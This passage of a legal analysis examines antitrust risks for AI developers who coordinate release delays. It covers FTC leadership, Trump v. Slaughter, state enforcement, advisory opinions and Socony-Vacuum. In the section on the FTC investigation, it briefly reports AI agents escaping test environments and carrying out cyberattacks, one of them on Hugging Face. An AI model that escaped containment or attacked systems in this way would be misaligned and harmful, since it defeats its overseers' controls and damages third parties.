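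An FTC case could still help private plaintiffs indirectly. A contested hearing produces testimony and internal messages, much of which becomes public. A plaintiff who suspects that the companies arranged their parallel delay, but lacks the facts to survive a motion to dismiss under *Twombly*, might find those facts in the hearing record. Companies often settle with the FTC before a hearing partly for this reason.

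State law is the larger risk. The Massachusetts statute from the U-Haul case is one example, but California's Unfair Competition Law may matter more because several leading developers are headquartered there. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined unfairness toward a competitor as conduct that threatens "an incipient violation of an antitrust law" or violates its policy or spirit. That definition is very close to the FTC's account of a standalone claim. Under the California law, private plaintiffs can win injunctions and restitution but not damages. The state's attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

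Restitution for a delayed model would be hard to calculate. A subscriber who paid $20 a month during the pause received the existing model, as advertised, and would have to show that the money was payment for something better. The attorney general's penalties would be easier to calculate, particularly if a court imposed one for each customer.

State officials can also obtain the monetary relief that *AMG* denies the FTC. In 2020 the FTC, New York and several other states sued the drug executive Martin Shkreli over contracts that kept generic versions of the drug Daraprim off the market. In 2022 a federal judge banned him from the drug industry for life and ordered him to pay $64.6 million. The payment rested on state law, so *AMG* did not prevent it. If the FTC wanted a money judgment over a joint delay, it would probably look for a state attorney general to sue alongside it.

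### Constitutional attacks on the tribunal

An AI developer facing an FTC complaint would probably challenge the tribunal as well as the charge. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have encouraged companies to do this, though they help in different ways.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a hedge fund manager had a right to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined him $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own administrative judge. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are a punishment traditionally imposed by courts of law, and that the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

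The decision probably gives a developer little help against a first order over a release restraint. The FTC's tribunal can order a company to stop but cannot fine it, and courts of equity traditionally granted such orders without a jury. A claim of unfair methods of competition also resembles an old common-law claim less than fraud does, because Congress deliberately chose a phrase with no settled meaning. The FTC must already go to federal court to seek penalties for breaking an order. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties can have a jury decide whether it broke the law, although the judge sets the amount.

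*Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) is more useful to companies because it affects when they can raise constitutional objections in court. Axon makes police body cameras, and the FTC had challenged its purchase of a competitor. Axon argued that the commissioners could not constitutionally act as both prosecutor and judge, and that the law made the FTC's administrative judges too hard to remove. It also claimed that the FTC had not lost a case in its own tribunal in 25 years. The FTC said that Axon had to finish the administrative case before raising these objections in court.

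All nine justices sided with Axon on that point. Justice Kagan wrote that being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding is an injury that a court cannot undo once the proceeding is over. The justices did not decide whether the FTC's tribunal was unconstitutional, and the agency dropped its case against Axon later that year.

Since then, companies have had mixed success in getting judges to halt agency proceedings. The most encouraging decision for them came in August 2025, when the Fifth Circuit upheld injunctions that stopped the National Labor Relations Board from pursuing SpaceX and two other employers. It held that the protections against removing the board's members and administrative judges were probably unlawful. Other appeals courts have required companies to show that such protections actually harmed them. (The president's power to remove FTC commissioners mostly affects which cases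 the agency brings.)

Even winning this argument outright might not help a developer for long. The Justice Department said in February 2025 that it would no longer defend administrative judges' double protection against removal. If a court struck down that protection, the FTC could hold the same hearing before a judge it could remove more easily, which might be no better for the developer.

However, delaying the administrative case would in itself benefit a company whose pause had already ended. While an injunction blocked that case, the FTC would have to rely on Section 13(b), which under *Shire* it could not use against conduct that was over and unlikely to resume soon. The three developers could sell their new models while the FTC waited to begin its hearing.

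## FTC leadership and the likelihood of a challenge

The FTC cannot begin a hearing over a joint delay until its commissioners vote for a complaint, and in December 2026 it has only two commissioners. The likelihood of a complaint depends largely on who they are, because Section 5 is vague enough for them to challenge or ignore most release restraints. The chair also controls what the staff investigate, and the president can now dismiss an uncooperative commissioner. Who the commissioners are matters less for the signed agreement, because customers and state officials could sue over it without the FTC.

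### What the chair can do alone

Commissioners have the most discretion over the shared testing scheme, for which the 2015 and 2022 policy statements support different results. They would have much less over the signed agreement, because a reviewing court would apply Sherman Act precedent regardless of the commissioners' views on AI.

The FTC's leaders can prevent a case much more reliably than they can win one, because they are almost completely free not to sue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision to leave a possible violation alone.

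The chair has more power than the other commissioners because a 1950 reorganization gave that office control over the staff, most spending and the division of work. A chair who dislikes a case can decline to assign staff to it. Investigations also need little agreement among commissioners. In November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 to authorize compulsory demands for information about AI products for ten years, and one commissioner can sign each demand under such a resolution.

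A complaint needs a majority of the commissioners who take part. The FTC's rules define a quorum as a majority of the members who are in office and have not recused themselves, so two commissioners can act for an agency that Congress designed for five. When there are only two, a tie defeats the complaint, so the chairman cannot charge an AI developer without the other commissioner's vote unless that commissioner is recused.

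### The present members

Andrew Ferguson has been FTC chairman since January 20, 2025. Mark Meador, a former Senate antitrust lawyer, joined him that April. Both are Republicans. A third Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, left later in 2025 to become a federal prosecutor in Utah. The Tech Policy Press transcript *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence From Trump at Hearing* records Ferguson and Meador answering questions on the agency's behalf.

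In November 2026, President Trump withdrew his nomination of David MacNeil, who runs the car accessory company WeatherTech, and nominated Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection work. Mufarrige was due before a Senate committee on December 1. Godoy (2026) reports in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that the administration was hurrying to get its nominees confirmed before Democrats take over Congress. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena on January 3, 2027.

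Mufarrige would be the third Republican, the most the law allows from one party. While he has led consumer protection, the agency has sued Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deception and demanded information about personalized pricing from Walmart, Uber and others. Those actions are weak evidence of how he would vote on a standalone competition claim. His arrival would give the commission three members, so Ferguson could lose one vote and still issue a complaint.

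### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC had two Republicans and three Democrats when Trump began his second term. He named Ferguson chairman on his first day, and Lina Khan, the previous chair, resigned a few weeks later. That left the agency evenly split until March 2025, when Trump fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump did not accuse either of the two commissioners he removed of any of these. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the power to remove them.

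Slaughter sued. A federal district judge ordered her reinstated, and the appeals court refused to suspend the order because a Supreme Court precedent directly covered her case. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices had ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt for firing an FTC commissioner without a cause the statute recognized. They reasoned that the agency's work was "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so a president had no right to control it.

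The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided 6–3 on June 29, ended that protection. Chief Justice Roberts began with the clause that gives "the executive Power" to one president. He relied heavily on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court had held that a president must be able to remove the people who carry out the laws for him. The FTC writes binding rules, brings and decides cases in its own tribunal, and sues companies in federal court. Roberts classified all three as executive power and wrote that this was "not a close case". He also wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," referring to the 1935 decision.

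Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice based on a disputed history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that she also predicted "chaos" over the questions the majority left open. One of these, whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officials such as administrative judges, affects the FTC's tribunal.

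The FTC kept all its powers over companies. Roberts noted in a footnote that when the Court has found a removal rule like this one unconstitutional, it has struck down only that rule and kept the rest of the statute. A developer might still argue that Congress would never have given so much power to an agency under presidential control, a doubt Justice Gorsuch raised in his concurrence. That argument goes against the Court's usual practice, so it is unlikely to stop a complaint.

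### From removal to influence over a case

Suppose the three developers sign their agreement and the president approves of it. Before 2026, he could say so and name a different commissioner as chair, but a majority of commissioners could still sue and keep their jobs. Now he can dismiss them before they vote. He can also dismiss commissioners who refuse to bring a case he wants, although he then needs the Senate to confirm replacements.

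The president's control over enforcement priorities is close to the center of what the ruling protects. Roberts included decisions about "how aggressively to pursue legal actions" in the president's executive power. The text of a February 2025 executive order went further, prohibiting officials, including those at independent agencies, from advancing on the government's behalf an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. If either announced that Section 5 does not cover safety agreements, FTC lawyers would find it hard to argue otherwise.

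The FTC was following White House policy on AI before the Court ruled. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, citing the administration's AI Action Plan. Ferguson had voted against the original order, so he needed no pressure to set it aside, and a president rarely needs to fire anyone when the chairman he picked already agrees with him.

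Presidential influence is more problematic once a case reaches a hearing. In *Myers*, which Roberts relied on, the Supreme Court said that a president cannot properly control how an official decides a particular case after a hearing, though he may remove the official for the decision afterward. Appeals courts have also thrown out FTC orders over unfair proceedings. The Fifth Circuit did so in *Pillsbury v. FTC* (1966) because senators had interrogated the chairman about the pending case, and the D.C. Circuit did so in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970) because the chairman had given a speech that appeared to prejudge the facts.

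If the president publicly told the commissioners to rule against a developer and they did, the developer would have a good argument under those decisions, but it would be making that argument several years after the pause. A customer who wanted the FTC to sue would have no such argument if the president stopped the agency from suing.

The ruling may weaken the agency in court too. Since *Loper Bright*, the FTC has had to persuade judges of its reading of Section 5, and they have less reason to accept it if it changes with each president.

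Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. The Senate cannot now stop the FTC from acting by refusing to confirm nominees, because the agency's quorum shrinks with its membership. But the president could veto a new quorum law, and Gorsuch thought presidents probably would veto bills that took power away from them.

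### Khan's standalone cases

Khan wanted the FTC to bring standalone Section 5 claims again, especially in online markets. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes her telling reporters that the rush to capture such markets can lead companies to "play fast and loose with the rules". She tried to revive these claims with the 2022 statement, and the first cases came within two months.

In January 2023 the FTC charged the Michigan security company Prudential Security and two makers of glass containers over non-compete clauses. Prudential's guards typically earned close to the minimum wage, and a guard who left for a competitor faced a $100,000 penalty. The complaints relied on Section 5 without alleging a Sherman Act violation. Wilson voted against all three complaints, and the companies settled.

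The agency's suit against Amazon, filed in September 2023, is more relevant to AI releases. Most of it alleges monopolization, but one standalone claim concerns a pricing tool called Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that the tool predicted when other online stores would copy an Amazon price increase, raised those prices, and kept them up once the others had followed. The FTC does not allege any agreement among the stores. Amazon says the tool was meant to stop its automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the tool years ago. In 2024 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss the FTC's claims, and he set the trial for February 2027.

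If the FTC wins on Nessie, it will have a judgment that one company can violate Section 5 by getting rivals to follow it. It has had no such judgment since it lost *Ethyl*. The decision would also come from a court in the Ninth Circuit, where the developers are based. It would not cover the parallel delay, in which each board had its own engineering reason to wait. It would be more useful against a developer that announced a postponement to see whether the others would copy it, and planned to release at once if they didn't.

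Khan's FTC also brought a case in its own tribunal. In September 2024 it charged three large prescription drug benefit managers over rebates that allegedly raised the price of insulin. Ferguson and Holyoak took no part in the case, so when Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025, no commissioner was left who could participate, and the agency had to suspend it. The case eventually resumed, and one of the three companies, Express Scripts, settled in February 2026.

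No appeals court has upheld a standalone Section 5 order from Khan's tenure. Her record shows that a determined chair can bring unfamiliar cases and get settlements from companies that would rather not fight, but not that the FTC would win a case over a joint AI delay.

### Ferguson on Section 5 and non-competes

Ferguson's opposition to Khan's largest use of Section 5, the non-compete rule, might suggest that he will abandon standalone claims. He voted against the rule in April 2024, arguing that the FTC had no authority to issue it. As chairman, he ended the agency's defense of it in September 2025.

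In the same week, though, the FTC charged Gateway Services, the country's largest pet cremation business, over non-competes that covered almost all of its roughly 1,800 employees. The clauses barred even hourly workers from taking a job in pet cremation anywhere in the United States for a year after leaving. Gateway settled and agreed to stop enforcing them. The FTC also sent warning letters to health care employers and staffing companies.

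The FTC brought the Gateway case under Section 5, but that alone does not make it a standalone Section 5 case, because a non-compete is a contract and the Sherman Act can also apply to it. The company settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC needed the wider reach of Section 5. Khan and Ferguson disagreed about whether to ban non-competes by rule, but much less about whether the FTC can challenge them one company at a time.

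In a speech that drew on Theodore Roosevelt's 1912 campaign, Ferguson noted that "narrow interpretation of the Sherman Act" was a main reason Congress passed the FTC Act. His emphasis on that history suggests he doesn't want the two laws to mean the same thing. By October 2025, Stratmann (2025), in *Anticipating FTC's Shift On Unfair Competition Enforcement*, had warned lawyers that the agency was "meaningfully shifting" its approach to Section 5. Meador, whose vote Ferguson needs, appears even keener to use Section 5 as a standalone power. According to Law360, he set out his plans for doing so on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay.

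Under Ferguson, the FTC has also continued some of Khan's cases, including the Amazon case and a suit against the tractor maker John Deere. He had voted against the Deere suit in January 2025 and criticized the outgoing majority for rushing to file it. But within months the FTC dismissed a price discrimination case against PepsiCo that Khan's majority had filed in her last week. An AI developer cannot assume that a change of chair will end an investigation, but it can reasonably hope for that if the case is new and the evidence is thin.

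### Coordination for a public purpose

Ferguson's record is most informative about rivals who say they are cooperating for the public good. In a list of proposals he circulated while seeking the chairmanship in 2024, he promised to pursue collusion over advertising boycotts and over environmental and diversity policies. The FTC has since acted on advertising boycotts and environmental policies.

In June 2025 the FTC approved Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic, a merger of two of the world's largest advertising groups, on the unusual condition that Omnicom not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Clients can still choose where their own advertisements appear. Ferguson and Holyoak voted for the order, and Meador took no part.

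The FTC's theory came from merger law. It alleged that combining the two companies would violate the Clayton Act and Section 5 by making it easier for the remaining large agencies to coordinate. As evidence of this danger, Ferguson pointed to earlier boycotts and to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which the World Federation of Advertisers had set up in 2019 to keep advertisements away from harmful content. The alliance published common definitions of such content, and its defenders said that each advertiser decided for itself how to apply them.

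That defense closely resembles what developers would say about a common danger threshold for AI models. The advertisers shared a standard, claimed a public benefit and denied having made any joint decision. The current leadership was not persuaded. But Omnicom wanted permission for a $13.5 billion merger and had good reason to accept a condition that did it little harm, so developers can learn more from the order about Ferguson's suspicions than about the law.

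The FTC later settled with major advertising firms. At a hearing the same day, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript, a senator congratulated the agency on that morning's settlement and said the firms had "effectively colluded to boycott conservative news sites". That is a supporter's description, not a court's finding. If the firms did agree among themselves, the FTC could rely on ordinary Sherman Act law and did not need a standalone Section 5 claim.

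The Clean Truck Partnership was a 2023 agreement between California's air regulator, the main manufacturers of heavy trucks and their trade association. The manufacturers promised to meet the state's emissions standards even if a court later held that California had no power to impose them. In return, the regulator relaxed some requirements and promised more notice of new requirements. The FTC investigated whether this was an unlawful agreement to restrict the supply of diesel trucks. It closed the investigation in August 2025 after four manufacturers and the association declared that they would not treat the deal as enforceable and would avoid similar ones.

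The FTC issued no complaint, so it never had to prove a theory. Section 1 covers agreements among manufacturers, so the FTC again did not need the wider reach of Section 5. Still, the case is uncomfortably close to the signed agreement. Competitors promised to limit what they would sell, for a reason many people thought good, and the FTC got them to renounce the promise without a hearing.

The agency took a similar position in a suit brought by Texas and other states, which accused the investment companies BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard of using their shares in coal producers to reduce output for the sake of the climate. In May 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a joint statement largely supporting the states' claims under the Sherman and Clayton Acts. They told the court that cutting carbon emissions was no defense. After taking that position, the FTC would find it awkward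 to say that preventing cyberattacks excuses an agreement to withhold AI models.

Ferguson's critics would say that these cases reflect politics, because the FTC has targeted climate policy and boycotts of conservative media. Their best evidence is a related investigation in which the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on ads appearing beside extremist posts on Musk's platform, X. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

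If the critics are right, the record is a poor guide to AI cases. AI safety has supporters and opponents in both parties, and the administration has at times restricted powerful models itself. Leaders who chose their targets by political sympathy could decide either way about a joint pause, depending on the president's view of the companies at the time.

### The request for an exemption

Ferguson responded to Amodei's request at Georgetown University on September 15, three days after the essay appeared. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. According to Godoy, he said that when companies ask Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors and protect the leading companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*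 interpreted his remarks as doubting the companies' sincerity.

His objection is mainly about barriers to entry. It applies to a licensing law that only the richest developers could satisfy, but it applies less well to the signed agreement, which binds three companies and leaves everyone else free to release. That would help smaller competitors for 90 days. He could still object that customers would lose competition among the three leaders, but he did not make that argument at Georgetown.

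The remarks also did not commit the FTC to anything. Ferguson spoke for himself and noted that Trump would set AI policy for the federal government. That describes fairly accurately how a decision on a joint pause would be made after *Slaughter*. Because Ferguson discussed no particular agreement, a developer would have trouble using the speech to disqualify him under *Cinderella*.

The administration had announced no general antitrust exemption for AI developers by early December. Its other statements have been mixed. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump backed self-regulation on September 29, the day AI leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that Ferguson has said, as other officials have, that companies should not release unsafe AI systems.

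A chairman who has told companies to postpone models with serious published flaws could hardly bring a case against three of them for doing so in parallel. He could more easily challenge the signed agreement, because he can consistently want every developer to hold back unsafe models and object when they promise one another to do it.

Since October, Ferguson has also been one of four leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, alongside the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). (Trump had just ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI developers, among others. The group has no statutory authority or budget, and it answers to the president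 and his chief of staff.

This gives the White House regular access to the person who decides what the FTC investigates. It also means Ferguson could learn of a planned joint delay through his coordinating role before he had to judge it for the FTC. Only the commissioners can make a decision for the FTC, so a friendly meeting between developers and the group would not count as one.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

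On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organizations over risks to consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

The investigation is not known to concern any agreement to slow down, and its timing suggests that it did not begin as a response to one, though accounts of when it began conflict. Constantin reports that an FTC spokesperson said it opened in the summer. A senior official told the *New York Post* that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that this was before the attack on the software platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. If the official was right about Hugging Face, the investigation began many weeks before Amodei's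 essay.

The FTC sent the formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Curi, citing one unnamed source, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source said the inquiry focuses on possible consumer protection violations, and that the FTC plans to make top executives testify and to question outside organizations later. No complaint was public by early December.

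The investigation could still matter to a joint delay because it increases the legal risk of releasing a dangerous model. A company that has promised customers adequate safeguards may face a deception charge if its agents attack someone, which gives each developer a further independent reason to wait.

The demands could also turn up evidence of coordination. An executive who explains why a model was late may have to produce messages about what competitors were doing. FTC staff who found a promise between rivals could pass it to the competition bureau. A developer's lawyers should therefore assume that anything said to a rival about timing may reach the FTC through an inquiry that began with something else.

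### Enforcers that do not need the FTC's permission

The Justice Department can sue over the signed agreement regardless of Ferguson's view. The two agencies normally decide between themselves which one takes a case. In 2024 they reportedly agreed that the FTC would look into Microsoft and OpenAI while the Justice Department looked into Nvidia, so the FTC might well go first. But the officials who made that arrangement have since left, and it would not prevent a criminal investigation.

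The Justice Department offers little protection against White House influence, since the president has always been able to fire its leaders. Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reports that Democrats challenged Adam Candeub, Trump's choice to head the department's Antitrust Division, about this influence. If the president wanted a joint pause to go ahead, he could probably keep both the department and the FTC from challenging it.

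He could not withdraw the subscribers' suit in *Buist*, because private plaintiffs can sue without a vote of the commissioners. A judge also applies the same Sherman Act whoever is chairman. The government could still try to influence the outcome by filing a statement of its views, as it did in the coal case. A court would consider the statement but could reject it.

State attorneys general are also independent. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI over claims it had allegedly made about the safety of its chatbot. They sued under state consumer protection laws, but they can also enforce the Sherman Act. Many of them are elected and have their own views about AI companies. To avoid a state challenge, developers would need all of the roughly fifty offices to choose not to sue.

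The FTC's leadership therefore matters most to whether the public invitation is challenged, because nobody else has a strong claim against it. Two commissioners who saw the chief executive's post as a sincere warning could make a challenge very unlikely.

### How a later Commission might differ

A president who takes office in January 2029 could replace the whole Commission immediately. Earlier presidents had to wait for resignations or for terms to expire, and they usually inherited some commissioners from the other party. Policy will probably swing more as a result, although the Senate can slow these swings by delaying nominees.

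A Democratic president might choose a chair whose views are close to Khan's. That chair would be more willing to bring a standalone claim over the shared testing scheme, and could rely on the existing policy statement if Ferguson never rescinds it. But the new chair would probably be no more sympathetic to the developers' request. In 2023 Khan said that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and she worried that a few large companies would control the technology. A chair who shared her views would distrust a pact among the leading developers for many of the same reasons as Ferguson.

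After a serious AI disaster or a near miss, a different chair might conclude that delaying releases is worth some loss of competition. The Commission could then publish guidance on safety cooperation and decline to challenge short pauses, but it could not bind its successors or stop customers from suing.

Another possibility is that future presidents will leave the opposing party's seats empty, as Trump has done. The public would then lose dissents like Ohlhausen's in 2015 and Wilson's in 2022. Neither commissioner had the power to stop the majority, but their dissents contain some of the clearest accounts of what the FTC's policies would allow. If the agency had only two members and they agreed, developers' lawyers would have less published material to work with.

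Developers also need to consider future enforcers. The FTC Act sets no deadline for an administrative complaint over an unfair method of competition, and customers generally have four years to sue for damages under the Sherman Act. If the three developers signed their agreement in December 2026 with the quiet approval of federal officials, they could still face a damages suit in 2030, and a complaint from commissioners chosen by the next president.

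## What official approval can and cannot protect

Developers who want more than quiet approval can ask for written approval. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over Amodei's waiver request suggests, because several existing procedures offer some protection, though the amount varies widely. Congress could stop customers from suing over the signed agreement, but a favorable letter from the FTC or the Justice Department could not. Praise from the White House is not binding on anyone.

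| Form of approval | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption enacted by Congress | Courts, both agencies and private plaintiffs, plus the states if the act covers state law | Congress, by repealing the act or letting it expire | Not over conduct the act covers |
| FTC advisory opinion from the commissioners | The FTC, in its dealings with the company that asked | A majority of the commissioners | Yes |
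| Justice Department business review letter | Nobody, since it states only a present intention | The department, at any time | Yes |
| Encouragement from the White House | Nobody | The president, without notice | Yes |

Congress would have to word even an exemption carefully. A bill that borrowed the Clayton Act's definition of "antitrust laws", which leaves out the FTC Act, could end the customers' suits but leave the FTC free to bring a standalone claim. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about computer attacks, avoids this gap by adding Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition to its definition. Exemptions can also expire. Congress set that act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed for about six weeks during the 2025 government shutdown.

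### Asking the FTC first

Sections 1.1 to 1.4 of *16 CFR Part 1* set out the Federal Trade Commission's rules on advisory opinions. Any person or company may ask for advice, but only about something it proposes to do, and the FTC does not answer hypothetical questions. The FTC ordinarily turns down a request if a government agency is already investigating substantially the same conduct, or if answering would require extensive investigation or testing.

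The subscribers' suit in *Buist* would not block a request, because no agency brought it. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't either, since it is not known to concern coordination. The testing condition is a bigger obstacle, because if the case for a joint hold depends on how dangerous a model is, the FTC can reply that it would have to test the model first. The developers would do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether they may exchange certain test results under certain rules.

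The applicant writes to the FTC's secretary. The letter should state the question, cite the provision of law, give every fact the applicant considers material and name the companies involved. The FTC may ignore letters about unnamed companies. All three developers should sign the request, because the rules protect only "the requesting party". The request should also say that nobody has yet promised to wait. Section 1 forbids the agreement itself, so developers who agreed to wait before asking would be sending the FTC evidence of a possible violation.

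Either the commissioners or their staff may answer a request for advice. The commissioners consider requests that raise a substantial or novel question without clear precedent, or that are of significant public interest. A joint AI pause would qualify on both grounds. The staff can advise on other requests.

A developer's protection depends heavily on whether the FTC's commissioners or its staff gave the advice. The commissioners can rescind staff advice and start a case, and the rules offer no protection to a company that relied on it. The commissioners can also rescind their own advice "where the public interest requires", but the FTC then promises not to proceed against the requesting party over what it did in good-faith reliance on that advice. This promise applies only if the party presented all the relevant facts fully and accurately, and stops promptly once the FTC notifies it of the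 change.

The FTC then publishes the request and the advice, including names and details, subject to limits on disclosure. A company can ask separately for confidential treatment of what it submitted, but customers' lawyers would still learn a good deal about the agreement from the FTC's website. A favorable opinion is also unlikely at present, because only two commissioners are in office, either could block one, and Ferguson has already spoken against exemptions.

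### If a new majority rescinds the opinion on day 45

Suppose the commissioners approve the signed agreement and the 90-day hold begins. The president then replaces some of them, and the new majority votes to rescind the approval. The developers receive notice on day 45.

The FTC's own rule bars it from charging the developers over the first 45 days if their application was complete and they now stop promptly. The rule does not define "promptly", but the developers would probably satisfy it by telling one another and the FTC in writing, within a day or two, that the promise is over. They could not justify continuing for the other 45 days by saying that the hold was already half finished.

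Rescission doesn't oblige anyone to release a model. Each board can decide again on its own, and may well choose to wait until day 90. If all three do so, however, they will resemble the companies in the parallel delay, except that they will also have recently agreed in writing to wait until exactly that date. Each would therefore need a new record of its own reasons, and none should discuss its new schedule with the others.

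An incomplete application could also lose the developers their protection for the first 45 days. If one of them had failed to mention that a chip shortage would have delayed its model anyway, the FTC could say that it never received all the relevant facts and bring a case over the whole period. If the FTC's staff had approved the plan but the commissioners had not, the FTC could bring that case even if the application was complete.

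Customers and the Justice Department could sue over all 90 days whether or not the FTC changed its mind. The opinion mainly prevents an order about future conduct, and the developers remain exposed to triple damages.

### Business review letters

The Justice Department's equivalent is the business review letter. A company describes its plan to the department's Antitrust Division. According to Felstead, the Division then says that it does not currently intend to sue, declines to state its intentions, or says that it will sue if the plan goes ahead.

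A favorable letter from the Justice Department is not a promise, and the department can change its mind without finding that the company did anything differently. The letter is still worth having in practice, because only the Justice Department can prosecute executives. According to its regulation on these letters, the department has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. The FTC, the states and private plaintiffs may disregard the letter.

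Felstead knew of no AI developer that had requested a business review letter from the Justice Department by late 2025. Felstead suggests that developers may hold back because the department could decline to state its intentions, which would leave them less certain than before and aware that they had drawn its attention to their plans. Felstead proposes that the department invite requests if it wants developers to cooperate on safety.

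Approval need not be slow. In March 2020 the FTC and the Justice Department promised to answer requests related to the pandemic within seven days, and the Justice Department soon cleared cooperation among distributors of medical supplies. But those distributors wanted to get more masks and gowns to hospitals, while developers seeking approval for the signed agreement would be asking to supply less.

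### The White House accord

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 did not ask to supply less. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

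1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

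Mascellino adds that the signatories promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a sentence that allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Under these terms, the companies did not promise to delay or withhold a model, and they set no common danger threshold. A company that follows the second step has to fix a problem, but it decides for itself whether to hold the model back in the meantime. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests nobody expects a court to enforce it.

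The regular meetings carry more legal risk than the four controls. Rivals may discuss how to audit a model, but the same people could easily move on to when they expect to release one. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told journalists the companies were "going to be policing each other". An executive who took this as permission to ask about a competitor's launch schedule would be making a serious mistake.

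It would be hard even to argue that the White House encouraged a slowdown. Earlier that day, Rugaber and colleagues report, Trump had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Altman, who did not sign the accord, said in a television interview that same day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The company had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. As Altman described it, that was OpenAI's own decision and needed no approval.

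### Socony-Vacuum and the oil companies' defense

If the president had asked the companies to wait, though, the leading case on that kind of approval would be *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s, small refiners in the Midwest and Southwest had more gasoline than they could store and sold the surplus cheaply. The major oil companies arranged that each would buy from particular small refiners, which they called "dancing partners". This kept the surplus from pulling down prices across the Midwest.

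The companies had evidence of official support. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had put industries under government codes, and Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, administered the one for oil. In a 1934 letter, he asked a Socony-Vacuum vice president to lead a committee that would help stabilize prices. The companies argued that federal officials knew about and approved the later buying program.

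The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. Justice Douglas wrote that the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the program or tacitly approved it. The 1933 act exempted conduct from antitrust law only if it was approved in the way the act prescribed, and the companies had never obtained that approval. Douglas thought any other rule would let "virtual volunteers" make national policy in place of Congress. The companies had also kept buying after the codes ended in 1935.

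The AI developers' position would be weaker in one respect, because Ickes had asked the oil industry to work on prices, while the accord calls for audits. The developers might try to distinguish the case by arguing that Congress provided a specific route to immunity in 1933 and has provided none for AI.

But Congress may have provided one in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead suggests for further study. It lets the president's officials organize voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defense. Companies that follow the procedure gain a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. A pause to prevent cyberattacks might fit the statute, but nobody has tested that. The White House is not known to have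 used Section 708 for the accord. If it encouraged a pause informally while this procedure was available, a court could apply Douglas's reasoning almost unchanged.

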